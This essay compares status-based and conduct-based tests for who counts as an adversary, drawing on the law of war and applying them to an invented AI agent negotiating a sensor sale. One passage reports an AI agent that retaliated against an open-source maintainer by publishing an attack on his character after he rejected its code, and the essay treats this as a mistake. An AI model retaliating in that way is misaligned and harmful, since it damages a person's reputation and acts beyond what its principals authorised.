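# Status-based and conduct-based criteria for treating someone as an adversary

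## What follows from calling someone an adversary

The law of war uses two criteria to determine whom soldiers may attack. Under the status criterion, members of a country's armed forces are open to attack because they belong to those forces, whatever they are doing. Under the conduct criterion, civilians are open to attack only while they commit specific hostile acts. Anyone who meets either criterion is an adversary, a person against whom an actor may take steps that would be wrong against a bystander. Litigants, traders and people who run online platforms also have to identify their adversaries, as do AI agents, the software systems to which companies now hand whole tasks such as negotiating a contract.

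Suppose an AI agent is negotiating on behalf of a manufacturer to sell temperature sensors to a company that runs refrigerated warehouses. The agent states in its offer that the sensors drift by less than half a degree a year. An engineer at the warehouse company, who has tested a few of them, writes on a public forum that the figure holds only at room temperature. If two other buyers read the post and start asking questions, is the engineer now an opponent?

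If belonging to the other side is enough, the engineer was an adversary before she posted the correction, and so is her colleague in payroll who has never heard of the sensors. If only conduct counts, the payroll clerk is not an adversary, and the engineer is one only if posting a correction is a hostile act, and only while that act lasts. A university lecturer with no tie to either company who posted the same correction would be judged the same way as the engineer under the conduct criterion, but would not be an adversary under the status criterion. The function criterion is a compromise that treats people as adversaries for as long as they hold a lasting role that consists of hostile acts. It would apply to the engineer if her employer kept her on staff to discredit suppliers during price talks.

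### Combatants, civilians and two kinds of war

Lawyers have worked hardest on this question for war, where a wrong answer can kill someone. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whoever started it. In its online casebook on IHL, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organisation that states have charged with promoting these rules, starts from the axiom that even in war, the only acceptable thing to do to an enemy is to weaken its military potential. Applying that axiom requires a definition of which people make up that potential, which the principle of distinction provides. Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, each side must always tell combatants apart from civilians and may aim its operations only at military objectives.

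Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. Civilians are everyone else, except inhabitants who take up arms together against an invader. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The duty to distinguish also requires combatants to let the enemy recognise them. Soldiers will keep sparing people who look like civilians only if they can expect those people not to shoot at them.

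A combatant has a right to fight that a civilian lacks. In exchange, he is a lawful target even when he is not fighting, until he is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Article 41 of the Protocol lists three ways to become so: falling into the enemy's power, clearly showing an intention to surrender, and being unable to defend oneself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. In each case the person must also refrain from hostile acts and from trying to escape. Conduct therefore matters even under a status criterion, because a soldier whose membership alone made him a target can stop being one by surrendering.

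All this fits wars between states, but many wars are not between states. According to the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), an international armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, however briefly and with however few casualties. In a non-international armed conflict, at least one party is an armed group rather than a state (wars of national liberation are a narrow exception). The threshold for these conflicts is higher, because the group must be organised and the violence must be intense. To assess organisation, courts look for signs such as a command structure, a headquarters and an ability to negotiate a ceasefire. To assess intensity, they consider factors such as the number of clashes, the weapons used and the number of people who have fled. A riot does not meet this threshold, so ordinary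 policing standards continue to govern it.

No central authority makes this classification, so the parties have to work out for themselves which rules bind them. The classification doesn't make either side's cause legitimate, and the same is true of calling an individual an adversary. A soldier defending his country against an unprovoked invasion is as lawful a target as the invader, and the engineer may be an opponent in the negotiation and still be right about the sensors.

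Diakonia's *Who is protected by IHL* notes that the word "combatant" has a legal meaning only in international conflicts. This is because a captured combatant is immune from punishment for having fought, and the ICRC casebook observes that no government would give up in advance its right to punish its own citizens for rebellion. But if everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, then in many civil wars all of a government's enemies are civilians, including those who are armed.

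### Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) of the Protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who never takes a direct part therefore never becomes a lawful target, however warmly she supports the war, and one who does take part is a lawful target only for as long as she does so. The Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work, confirms that the rule is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, and that it applies in both international and non-international armed conflicts.

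The treaties do not define taking a direct part in hostilities. The most detailed attempt at a definition is the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote it, drawing on five meetings held between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 experts from armies, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. The experts did not all agree, and the ICRC presents the text as its own non-binding view. Under the guidance, an act must pass three tests, concerning the harm it is likely to do, how directly it does that harm, and whether its purpose is to help one party against another. General support for a war, such as growing food for an army or working in an arms factory, is not enough.

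A civilian who passes the tests remains a civilian, but her protection is suspended until her participation ends. According to Melzer's footnotes, enemy forces may meanwhile target her. They may also leave her out of the proportionality assessment, in which a commander must weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain from striking another target nearby. An adversary in this sense is someone whom one may deliberately harm and whose accidental harm no longer counts against a plan. An AI agent could make either change in how it treats the engineer without making the other. For example, it might never act against her but stop taking into account the harm its actions cause her.

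### Open to attack, guilty, without rights

People who call someone an enemy often mean that he may be attacked, that he has done wrong, and that he has forfeited any claim to decent treatment. The law of war separates these claims.

Whether someone may be attacked is a separate question from whether they are guilty of a crime. A conscript who fires on enemy troops within the rules is open to attack but has committed no crime. If the enemy captures him, they can hold him prisoner but cannot punish him for having fought. A civilian who plants a mine for a rebel group is open to attack while she does it, although the ICRC's position is that IHL neither forbids nor licenses her participation. Once she has finished and gone home, soldiers may no longer attack her on that ground, but her own state may still try her for murder or treason. Nobody may attack a war criminal held in a cell, even though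 he is guilty.

The standards of proof also differ. A criminal court needs a strict standard, but the ICRC accepts that a soldier can reach only the certainty that the circumstances allow, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to either side. If doubt remains after every feasible check, the soldier must presume that the person is protected. A finding that justifies an attack therefore doesn't establish the person's guilt. Urgency excuses the looser standard, but an agent negotiating over temperature sensors can seldom claim it, because the agent can nearly always wait an hour and ask a human.

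A lawful target keeps several rights. Nobody may order that there be no survivors, or use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Fighters may use ruses such as camouflage and false information, but they may not commit perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by faking a surrender or otherwise exploiting the enemy's trust in the law's protections. Everyone in enemy hands, fighter or not, must be treated humanely.

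The ICRC goes further and argues that attackers may use no more force than the situation requires, even against a lawful target. Its example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who passes targeting information to an air force by phone. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the other side firmly controls the area around the restaurant, its troops may be able to arrest him at no extra risk to themselves or anyone nearby, and on this view they then ought not to kill him. This claim is less secure than the others. The treaty bans perfidy, but no specific provision regulates how much force a soldier may use against a lawful target, so the ICRC derives this limit from general principles of necessity and humanity. Its own casebook acknowledges that parts of the guidance have proved controversial.

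### Three decisions for an AI agent

An agent, human or artificial, acts on behalf of a person or organization called the principal. In the invented case, the principal is the sensor maker. A counterparty is a person or agent on the other side of a deal, whose interests may conflict with the principal's. The warehouse company and anyone it sends to negotiate are counterparties. The question of whether the engineer is an opponent consists of three decisions.

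The agent need not serve anyone who is not its principal, and that covers nearly everybody. The engineer is not its principal, so it need not follow her instructions or try to get her a good price. This follows from her role in the dealing, not from anything she has done. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. But not being a principal does not make someone an adversary, since the lecturer and every passer-by are not principals either.

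The agent must also decide against whom it may use ordinary moves, the steps that the rules of a contest allow against any opponent. In a negotiation, it may keep its lowest acceptable price to itself, hold out for better terms, or underbid a rival supplier. In a lawsuit, it may file a motion. Such moves can cost the other side a great deal of money, but they need no special excuse, because people who enter a contest accept that others will try to win it. This reasoning covers only people who are in the contest. If the agent answers the engineer's post with the full test data, it makes an ordinary move in a public argument that she started. Filing a motion against the lecturer in a lawsuit to which he is not a party would not be an ordinary move, because he is a bystander.

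Exceptional measures, such as blocking someone, accusing her in public, or reporting her to her employer, a platform or the authorities, need a special justification. They affect her livelihood and reputation beyond the deal itself, and the agent often cannot undo them.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun looked into Scott Shambaugh's background and published an attack on his character after he rejected its code contribution, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project required a human to take responsibility for new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. He did not know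 at the time whether a human had told the agent to retaliate or whether it had read the refusal as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful.

If that guess is right, the agent made its mistake before any choice between status and conduct came up. Shambaugh belonged to no opposing side, because there was no contest. He had rejected a piece of code, as maintainers do every day. Lawyers ask whether an armed conflict exists before they ask who may be a target in it, and asking in that order would have been useful here.

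The warehouse case is harder, because the contest is real and the engineer does work for the other side. In war, finding that someone is a combatant is enough to permit killing them. An agent in a negotiation has a range of possible responses, and what justifies a mild one may not justify a severe one. It owes the engineer no service, and it can rebut her post without first deciding whether she is an adversary. But before it tells her employer that she is spreading falsehoods, or asks the forum to ban her, it has to know whether working for the warehouse company is enough to make her a fair target, or whether she must have done something, and what.

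## The case for status: belonging to the other side is enough

The engineer's job at the warehouse company would be enough to make her a target if negotiators followed the rule that armies follow.

### Who belongs to an army

Article 43 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines a party's armed forces as all organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to that party for its subordinates' conduct. They must have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. A state that absorbs an armed police force into its army has to tell the other side. The ICRC explains that a state's own law determines who is a member of its regular forces, and that uniforms and insignia make membership visible. Membership ends when someone leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, whether through a full discharge or as a reservist the army has stood down, so a soldier on weekend leave is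 still a member.

Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who is not in the other group, so nobody can fall between the two and have the protections of neither.

Militias and resistance movements are harder to classify. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 sets four conditions for them: a responsible commander, a fixed sign that others can recognise at a distance, openly carried weapons, and obedience to the laws and customs of war. In the ICRC's view, these conditions determine whether a captor must treat a captured fighter as a prisoner of war and refrain from punishing him for having fought, not whether he belongs to the armed forces. Otherwise a guerrilla who hid his rifle under a coat would count as a civilian, and fighters could gain civilian protection by disguising themselves. Similarly, a soldier caught spying can lose prisoner-of-war status but still belong to his army. Since no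 national law lists the members of most irregular forces, the ICRC identifies them by their function, as it does the members of rebel groups.

The results are harsh for regular soldiers, whom an enemy may kill while they sleep in their barracks or cook dinner for their unit. The Hague Regulations of 1907 had separated the members of an army who fight from those who do not, but Blum (2010) recounts in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* that the negotiators of the 1977 Protocol considered that distinction and rejected it. According to the Protocol's official commentary, an army clerk or lawyer has the right to fire a weapon, and it doesn't matter whether he ever does. In 1993, Bosnian Serb forces shelled a football match that off-duty Bosnian soldiers were playing in a Sarajevo car park in front of about 200 spectators. An international tribunal convicted the commander responsible, but only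 for the harm to civilians, and found nothing unlawful in targeting the players.

The status rule already makes some exceptions based on role and conduct. The law protects medics, chaplains, those who have surrendered and soldiers who work only in civil defence from attack. A medic loses this protection if she commits hostile acts outside her medical role. Aircrew who bail out of a stricken plane may not be attacked until they land, a rule that Blum traces partly to admiration for pilots in the First World War.

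### One rule for everyone in uniform

The bluntness of the rule has advantages. A recruit who puts on a uniform knows that the enemy may now shoot at him, and a civilian knows that she has not taken on that risk. Keshavarz and Parsa (2019), in *Targeted by Persuasion*, describe the uniform as a designed object that convinces an attacker that some bodies are targets and others are not. The attacker often has only seconds to judge. Blum opposes the rule, but she grants that it lets soldiers decide quickly without extra danger to themselves, is easy to teach, and allows outsiders to check afterwards whether an army followed it. Under an American field manual that she cites, once commanders have declared a force hostile, troops may fire on its members without waiting for a hostile act.

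A status rule also leaves less to the judgment of people who may be frightened or prejudiced. Blum concedes that if soldiers had to decide which enemies were dangerous, a commander might consider a religious zealot a threat even while the zealot was swimming in a lake, yet think he could spare an Iraqi conscript. Under a status rule, the commander's opinion of a man's beliefs does not affect whether the commander may shoot him.

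Status-based criteria benefit people outside the army the most. In the fifth century, Augustine viewed a just war as a punishment that permitted killing anyone on the guilty side. Hugo Grotius began to separate who may be killed from whose cause is just only in the seventeenth century. A hypothetical case in Rosenzweig's *When you have to shoot, shoot!* (2024) shows how much weight modern law gives to civilians. An attacker can strike either ten special forces soldiers with twenty civilians nearby or a hundred drone operators with ten civilians nearby. The two targets have equal military value, and everyone at the chosen target will die. On Rosenzweig's reading of the law, the attacker must choose the drone operators, even though this kills 110 people instead of 30.

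The philosophers Larry May and Asa Kasher want attackers to judge soldiers individually. Blum points out that their approach would save the soldier in the lake but expose the owner of a munitions factory to attack, whom the present law probably protects. Anyone who wants to replace membership with contribution to the war faces this serious difficulty, because many civilians contribute more than many soldiers do. C. A. J. Coady would add the political leaders of an unjust war and its weapons scientists to the list of targets. Michael Green argues that voters in a democracy share responsibility too. Limiting targets to members of the army prevents the list from expanding in this way.

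George Mavrodes, another philosopher, concluded that the line is a useful convention with no deeper moral basis, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The least deadly way to settle a war would be a duel between two champions, but no state would accept the result, so states limit the fighting to their armies instead. On this account, it doesn't matter what the cook has done to deserve being killed. He is exposed to attack as part of an arrangement that spares everyone at home. Mavrodes accepted that states should switch to a better arrangement if they can find one.

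A status rule protects people only to the extent that it defines the adversary narrowly. Augustine's rule was also a status rule, but it covered a whole people. A company is more like a people than an army in this respect, since the payroll clerk belongs to it as much as the chief negotiator does.

### Walzer's bathing soldier and Kutz's invading sergeant

A convention may seem a weak reason to kill a particular man. In his memoir *Good-bye to All That* (1929), the poet Robert Graves recalled looking through a telescopic sight during the First World War and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting someone naked, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired.

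The political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses the incident in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), alongside other stories of soldiers who came upon an enemy off guard and did not want to shoot. Walzer sympathises with their reluctance but concludes that the sergeant violated nobody's rights. The bather had "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man", even if he had little choice in the matter, and taking off his clothes did not change that. Walzer claims that soldiers are dangerous as a class, which separates each of them from every civilian, but not that every soldier is dangerous at every moment.

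Blum finds this circular. States designate soldiers as their agents, and the designation then makes the soldiers targets, but nothing in the argument explains why only soldiers, or all soldiers, should be agents of the state. Noam Zohar replies that nations fight wars, and that people in the national uniform embody the nation's agency while civilians remain individuals first. This describes the distinction clearly, but a skeptic will still ask how putting on a uniform could make so large a difference.

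Kutz (2004), in *The Difference Uniforms Make*, compares soldiers with criminals. In one of his stories, Taylor waits in a getaway car while two friends rob a liquor store, and the owner's wife shoots one of them dead. A court convicts Taylor of murder, though he killed no one, because each member of a criminal group answers for the foreseeable results of the group's plan. In another story, Sergeant Blue takes part in his country's invasion of an oil-rich neighbour and kills the soldiers guarding a refinery. His captors may hold him until the war ends, but they may not punish him for the killings, because he too acted as part of a group.

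Kutz argues that the same principle applies in both cases. People who join a shared project answer, as members, for what the group does, however little they contribute. War is the shared project of a political community. Kutz takes from Rousseau the idea that war is a relation between states, in which individuals meet as enemies only because they are soldiers. Blue killed as a participant in his nation's act, so the other state's quarrel is with his nation. The other state may fight his army, prosecute his leaders and demand reparations, but it should not treat what he did as private murder. The same membership exposes him to attack, since his privilege to kill comes with his enemies' privilege to kill him.

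This permission is political, not moral. If the invasion was unjust, Blue wronged the guards he shot. In cases of the most extreme injustice, Kutz would also let the other side punish Blue.

The argument supports membership as a criterion better than it supports uniforms. Kutz's third character, Gray, crosses a border to join partisans resisting Blue's army. She follows the laws of war but wears no uniform, and the occupiers imprison her as a criminal. For Kutz, clothing is only evidence of commitment to a common cause, and undisciplined mercenaries could dress alike. Gray should therefore have the same immunity as Blue, as long as her group can discipline its members, has political aims and has some chance of achieving them. Without those limits, any sufficiently large gang could claim to be at war. Article 44 of the Protocol goes some way towards this view by letting fighters who cannot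 distinguish themselves from civilians keep combatant status if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while visibly deploying for an attack.

Kutz is also unconvinced by the usual practical argument for uniforms, that immunity rewards fighters for wearing them. Fighters without uniforms, who face punishment just for fighting, have little more to lose by killing civilians. Chehtman, in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, makes the related complaint that the law is unfair because it applies the same rules to both sides but gives combatant status to only some of the people who fight.

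Unlike Mavrodes, Kutz gives a reason to think that membership can matter in itself. But his principle doesn't explain why only members of the army should be open to attack. He accepts that ordinary citizens share responsibility for a decision to go to war, so if taking part in the nation's project were enough, they would be open to attack too. Protecting them still requires the practical case for sparing people outside the army. His account also makes membership depend on what someone has joined. The warehouse company's payroll clerk has agreed to make sure people get paid, and it would be a stretch to say that she has joined a dispute about sensors.

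### Counting threat as well as membership

Blum would keep the presumption that soldiers may be attacked because of their membership, but facts showing that a particular soldier posed little or no threat would rebut it. This would mirror the rule for civilians. An attacker would judge the threat by the soldier's role, the time and the place.

Blum's case is strongest on soldiers' roles. An enemy may shoot an army cook, but probably not a cook who makes the same meals for a private contractor. Blum would protect soldiers whose jobs civilians often do without losing their own protection, including military lawyers, finance staff, spokespeople and band members. Such overlaps have become common. During the Vietnam War the American military had about one contractor for every five people in uniform, while in Bosnia, and in Iraq when Blum was writing, the numbers were roughly equal. The law also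 sets a stricter test for attacking objects than for attacking people. An army may attack a soldier who shows visitors around a tank in a museum, but not the tank itself, because it may destroy an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage.

Time and place are harder to judge. A pilot is no danger while asleep or on leave, and the footballers in Sarajevo were unarmed and away from their posts. Retreating soldiers are the most difficult case. In February 1991, American forces took small-arms fire from the direction of a five-mile column of Iraqi troops withdrawing from Kuwait, and attacked the column two hours later. Rosenzweig puts the Iraqi dead at about 400. The attack was lawful, but Blum writes that the outcry over pictures of what reporters called the Highway of Death forced the American leadership to end the campaign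 soon afterwards. Under her test the attack would be open to challenge. The obvious reply is that those soldiers had not surrendered and could have regrouped and fought again.

Blum lists several other objections to her proposal. Armies would need more intelligence and more legal advice before each attack. Those with better technology would have heavier duties, which might discourage them from acquiring it. Some forces would ignore the standard while their enemies obeyed it, and courts would find violations harder to prove. She answers that armies already do much of this work. They sort hostile civilians from peaceful ones, often when neither group wears a uniform, and they could use the same surveillance to tell a cook from a commander. Different uniforms or berets could mark soldiers who don't fight. Returning to the proposal in Opinio Juris' *LJIL Symposium* (2013), she accepted that it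 would complicate the rules but insisted on weighing the complication against the lives lost in battle. She would drop or rewrite her amendments if they made it significantly riskier or costlier for a party to fight its war effectively.

These replies work well for exemptions based on a person's role, but less well for exemptions based on whether he is dangerous at a given moment. The law already exempts medics and chaplains because of their role and has them wear a distinctive emblem, so an exemption for cooks would extend a practice that armies know how to follow. But no emblem can show that a sleeping pilot will not fly tomorrow, and if he does fly, sparing him may lead to other people's deaths. Rosenzweig's more modest proposal avoids this problem. If an attacker can either kill a fighter pilot or destroy an empty fighter jet, with equal military benefit, current law gives no reason to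 prefer the jet. Rosenzweig would have the attacker count the pilot's life in making that choice, which doesn't require anyone to work out how dangerous the pilot is at that moment.

### Responsibility for an unjust threat

Kutz (2013), in *LJIL Symposium*, places the American philosopher Jeff McMahan's writing at the core of a body of work that analyses the ethics of war through individuals instead of states. McMahan thinks a person is liable to attack only if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat, so neither membership nor threat is enough. A robber who exchanges fire with a police officer cannot plead self-defence, even though the officer is threatening his life, because the officer has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion are in the officer's position, so the invaders wrong them by killing them, whatever uniform the soldiers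 wear and however dangerous they are.

Under the criterion, the sensor maker clearly has no ground for acting against the engineer if what she wrote is true. She works for the other side and her post threatens the sale, but in that case the threat isn't unjust.

The usual objection, which Blum traces to Grotius, is that wars have no neutral judge. Nearly every party believes its cause is just, so a rule that restrained only the unjust side would restrain almost nobody. Responsibility also varies between individuals in ways an enemy cannot see. A well-informed farmer who spreads his government's propaganda may be more to blame than a naive conscript from the same village. McMahan accepts much of this about the law, and he doesn't propose that soldiers assess one another's guilt before they fire. He disagrees with Walzer about whether the sergeant wronged the man in the bath, and a person could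 side with McMahan on that and still want armies to keep the existing rule.

This makes the defence of status depend on ignorance. Soldiers use membership because they cannot find out who is in the right, or who is to blame, before they have to act. The defence is much weaker where someone can find out the facts, as a laboratory could by measuring how far the sensors drift.

### Punishing people for what they are

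American criminal law limits the use of status as grounds for punishment. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court considered a state law that made narcotics addiction a crime, with a minimum of 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer had seen needle marks on Lawrence Robinson's arms. The Court held that jailing someone for an addiction was cruel and unusual punishment, and compared it to jailing him for having a common cold. California could still punish people for buying, selling or using drugs, but it could not convict someone for being addicted, since that made him guilty at every moment, whether or not he had ever used drugs in the state.

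In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Court declined, by six votes to three, to extend the principle. The Oregon city punished people for camping on public land, and homeless residents argued that this punished them for being homeless. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the ban covered an act and applied equally to a homeless person, a backpacker on holiday and a student protester. The majority did not overrule *Robinson*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that everyone has to sleep, so if people have nowhere else to go, a ban on sleeping outside with a blanket punishes them for what they are. Her argument also raises a problem for conduct rules, because a rule about acts can single out a group whose members cannot avoid the act.

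It seems strange that an army may kill a man because of what he is when a state may not jail him for 90 days for the same reason. Taylor's conviction doesn't resolve this, since the court convicted him for joining a robbery, and many conscripts never chose to join an army.

Defenders of the status criterion can reply that losing protection is not a punishment, because the law of war separates exposure to attack from guilt. Punishment expresses blame for something in the past, so it requires a wrongful act. An enemy who attacks an army cook is only trying to weaken the cook's army and is not accusing him of anything.

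The reply is sound within its limits, but it partly helps Blum's argument. If the point of killing the cook is to weaken the enemy, then it matters whether killing him does so, and the defender has to rely on the claim that armies cannot check each cook. The reply also covers only measures that carry no blame. When a company's agent tells an engineer's employer that she has been spreading falsehoods, it is accusing her of wrongdoing, and where she works is not evidence that she did it.

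## The case for conduct: the Red Cross's three tests

Judging people by what they do, rather than whom they work for, requires deciding which acts count. For a long time, governments and courts mostly did this by giving examples. Under the British military manual, a civilian who mans an anti-aircraft gun takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives a military transport vehicle does not. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that collecting intelligence on the army was direct participation and that selling fighters food or medicine was not. Schmitt's *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) describes the criteria behind such lists as vague and somewhat instinctive.

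### From lists to tests

The ICRC wrote its *Interpretive Guidance* to replace the lists with criteria. Schmitt, a law professor who attended the expert meetings behind it, recalls that the experts began in 2003 by making another list. They soon agreed that capturing soldiers counted and that working in a canteen or a munitions factory did not, but they disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Everyone accepted that the enemy could destroy the truck. Some thought the enemy could also kill the driver, even when he was away from the truck, while others thought he kept full civilian protection.

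The experts needed a principle to settle such cases. They considered whether the person intended to harm the enemy, but soldiers can seldom judge intentions in battle. They also considered how near the person was to the front, but that is a poor guide when weapons can strike from far away. A test of military control would miss civilians who act on their own. More of the experts supported asking how critical the act was to the use of violence, though some remained dissatisfied.

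The ICRC had hoped for a text that all the experts could support. Schmitt recounts in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that a significant number of them instead asked it to delete their names so they wouldn't be mistaken for supporters. The ICRC published the guidance without naming any participants. Only states can make this law, through treaties or through practice they regard as obligatory, so the guidance's influence depends on how persuasive armies and courts find it.

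The ICRC restricts participation to specific acts mainly because soldiers would otherwise have to judge a civilian's past and intentions. To target her between hostile acts, they would have to work out whether she had committed such acts repeatedly and meant to do so again. The ICRC thinks such guesses would inevitably lead to attacks on the wrong people. *'Direct Participation in Hostilities'*, an assessment of the guidance by the Australian government lawyer Van der Toorn, gives a further reason, which is that a looser reading would blur the difference between losing protection briefly because of an act and losing it continuously because of a status or function.

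While he was still drafting the guidance, Melzer answered written comments from 26 of the experts in a personal capacity (Melzer 2008, *Expert Comments & Elements of Response*). Some people favoured a concept of "continuous" participation for armed groups that fight without belonging to either side. Melzer replied that this would remove a safeguard against the arbitrary use of military force on members of drug cartels, criminal gangs and violent protest groups, whom the police normally deal with.

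A conduct criterion also gives civilians some control over their own safety. A woman who supports the rebels, is married to one and hangs their flag in her window can stay safe by not fighting for them, at least if the army follows the rule. (For members of armed groups who have a lasting fighting role, the ICRC uses a separate criterion.)

The three tests that an act must pass are, in the ICRC's terms, threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

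### Threshold of harm

An act reaches the threshold if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from direct attack. "Likely" means that the harm could reasonably be expected in the circumstances. A civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses has therefore taken a direct part in hostilities, and the soldier may respond before anyone is hit.

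Military harm counts however minor it is. The ICRC includes almost anything that makes the enemy's military task harder, even without violence, such as disrupting its supplies, clearing its mines, tapping its high command's phones or guarding captured soldiers so that their own side cannot free them. Schmitt agrees with this breadth and objects only to the word "threshold", because the test concerns the kind of harm rather than the amount.

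Harm to civilians has to be more serious than harm to the military to reach the threshold. A sniper who shoots at people in a market reaches it even if no soldier is affected. Someone who cuts off a town's water or deports its inhabitants does not, unless this also has a military effect. The ICRC bases this on the treaties, which describe hostilities as ways of injuring the enemy and attacks as acts of violence. Schmitt sees no good reason to limit the test to violence, and would include any harmful act against civilians that belongs to a side's war strategy or has an evident relationship with the fighting. A gang that takes hostages to force an army to withdraw, for example, may have a closer connection to the war than a lone sniper has.

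This disagreement matters less than it appears to, because others may still use force against a deporter whose conduct fails the test, under the rules for policing and self-defence. But those rules are stricter, and Schmitt worries that during a war they would prevent an army from mounting an ordinary military operation to stop a massacre.

Refusing to help does not count as harm, so a civilian who declines to act as an informant, scout or lookout has not harmed the army that asked her, whatever her reasons. By the same reasoning, an engineer who merely declined to vouch for a supplier's sensors would not have harmed the supplier. This is useful to state because a side that is losing may find it easy to regard everyone who will not help as an enemy.

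Schmitt accepts the point about refusals but objects that the ICRC also leaves out active help. For example, civilians who repair a bombed runway at a forward airfield strengthen one side, but it is hard to identify a specific harm they have done to the other. Schmitt argues that in war a gain for one side usually weakens its opponent, and would therefore count benefits as well as harms.

The ICRC excludes general help because nearly everyone provides some. Civilians sell fuel, generate electricity and pour concrete, and an army needs all of these. Schmitt answers that the causation test can filter out remote contributions. That seems right, but it also narrows the disagreement. Under the ICRC's rules on preparation, mechanics who patch the runway for a particular raid probably already count as taking part in it. The remaining disagreement is about mechanics who repair the runway because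 the air force will eventually need one.

### Direct causation

Under the ICRC's definition, an act must bring about the harm in one causal step to count as a direct cause. Conduct that only builds up or maintains a side's capacity to do harm is indirect. This includes designing, making and paying for weapons, and recruiting the people who will use them.

Applied literally, the requirement that an act directly cause harm would exclude many people who are obviously fighting. In a drone strike, one person flies the aircraft, another marks the target, others collect data, control the missiles or relay orders, and a commander oversees them all. The ICRC notes that only a few of them do anything that would directly cause harm by itself. It therefore also counts an act that is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. Under this rule, training a team for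 a planned raid counts, but giving recruits general weapons training does not.

Whether an act counts as direct participation does not depend on whether the harm could have happened without it. An army could not fight without food and money, yet the farmer and the banker are not direct participants. If five people keep watch during an ambush, all five take a direct part, even though the attackers could probably manage with four. An unbroken chain of events leading from the act to the harm is not enough to make the act direct either.

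The other shortcut is to ask how close the act was to the harm in time and place. The ICRC accepts closeness only as a sign that an act may be direct. A civilian who lays a mine directly causes the explosion, even if it happens a month later and he is hundreds of kilometres away. A cook who serves soup in a trench during a battle is close to the killing, but feeding soldiers is still indirect.

Schmitt thinks the ICRC cannot mean "one causal step" literally. Gathering intelligence on the battlefield is generally accepted as direct participation, yet someone may have to combine a report with others, analyse it and send it to the troops before it has any effect. Schmitt would stop counting steps and ask only whether an act was integral to the fighting, including when a person acts alone. He argues that soldiers understand what is integral to an operation much better than they understand legal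 theories of causation.

Schmitt is persuasive that counting causal steps is a weak test. The ICRC needs the integral-part rule to cover a drone crew, which is an ordinary case, so the single-step test settles little when people fight in teams. But the limits of "integral" are unclear. Schmitt would extend it to an instructor who teaches someone to use a suicide vest without knowing where or when the attack will happen because, he argues, an attack is almost certain and will come soon. That argument relies on how close the harm is, which the ICRC treats only as an indication. His test would probably fit more closely with what armies do, but it would also require a soldier to estimate how soon an unknown attack was coming.

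### Belligerent nexus

Many kinds of violence committed under cover of war have nothing to do with the war. An act therefore has to be specifically designed to do the required harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. The ICRC judges this design by the act itself, based on whether an observer could reasonably see it, in the circumstances, as an attempt to help one side by hurting the other.

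A participant's motives are mostly irrelevant, and the experts were almost unanimous that soldiers cannot reliably establish them during an operation. Schmitt mentions civilians in Iraq who planted roadside bombs to make a living and were paid for each one. Their acts still had a belligerent nexus because the bombs were aimed at one side's soldiers. Civilians forced to fight and children below the lawful recruitment age can also lose their protection.

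The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a driver who doesn't know that someone has hidden a remote-controlled bomb in his van. Although the operation is hostile, he isn't really doing anything hostile himself. He keeps his protection, and an attacker must count his life when weighing the expected harm to civilians. But a soldier who sees the van approaching a roadblock can't tell this driver from one who knows about the bomb, so the exception may help the driver very little there.

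Several common kinds of violence fail this test:

- **Self-defence.** A villager who shoots a soldier to stop him from looting her house or raping her daughter is not taking part in hostilities. If she were, her resistance would make the soldier's unlawful attack lawful.
- **Ordinary crime.** Bank robbers may exchange fire with police during a war, and thieves may steal army equipment to use themselves. Neither is trying to help a party win.
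- **Civil unrest.** A riot can weaken a government and please its enemies, but people who riot are mainly expressing anger at the authorities.

The same physical act may or may not count as taking a direct part in hostilities, depending on its purpose. Villagers who block a road so that insurgents can get away take a direct part, but refugees who hold up an army by filling the same road as they flee do not.

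Schmitt calls this the least controversial of the tests but would change one word, so that an act counts if it supports one party *or* harms another. Early in the Iraq war, some Shia militias opposed both sides and hoped to take power after the government's defeat. They meant to harm a party to the war without supporting another, so the ICRC's wording does not cover them. Some of the experts had raised similar cases, and one found it bizarre to call a force as organised as Hezbollah civilian if it was not fighting on a state's behalf.

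Melzer argued in 2008 that people who support neither side of a conflict can hardly be taking part in its hostilities. If their own violence is intense enough and they are organised enough, they are fighting a separate war, and their opponents may treat their forces as enemy forces. Otherwise, their violence is a matter for the police. This answer works well for a group like Hezbollah, but less well for a new militia in its first days, when nobody can yet say whether a separate war has begun.

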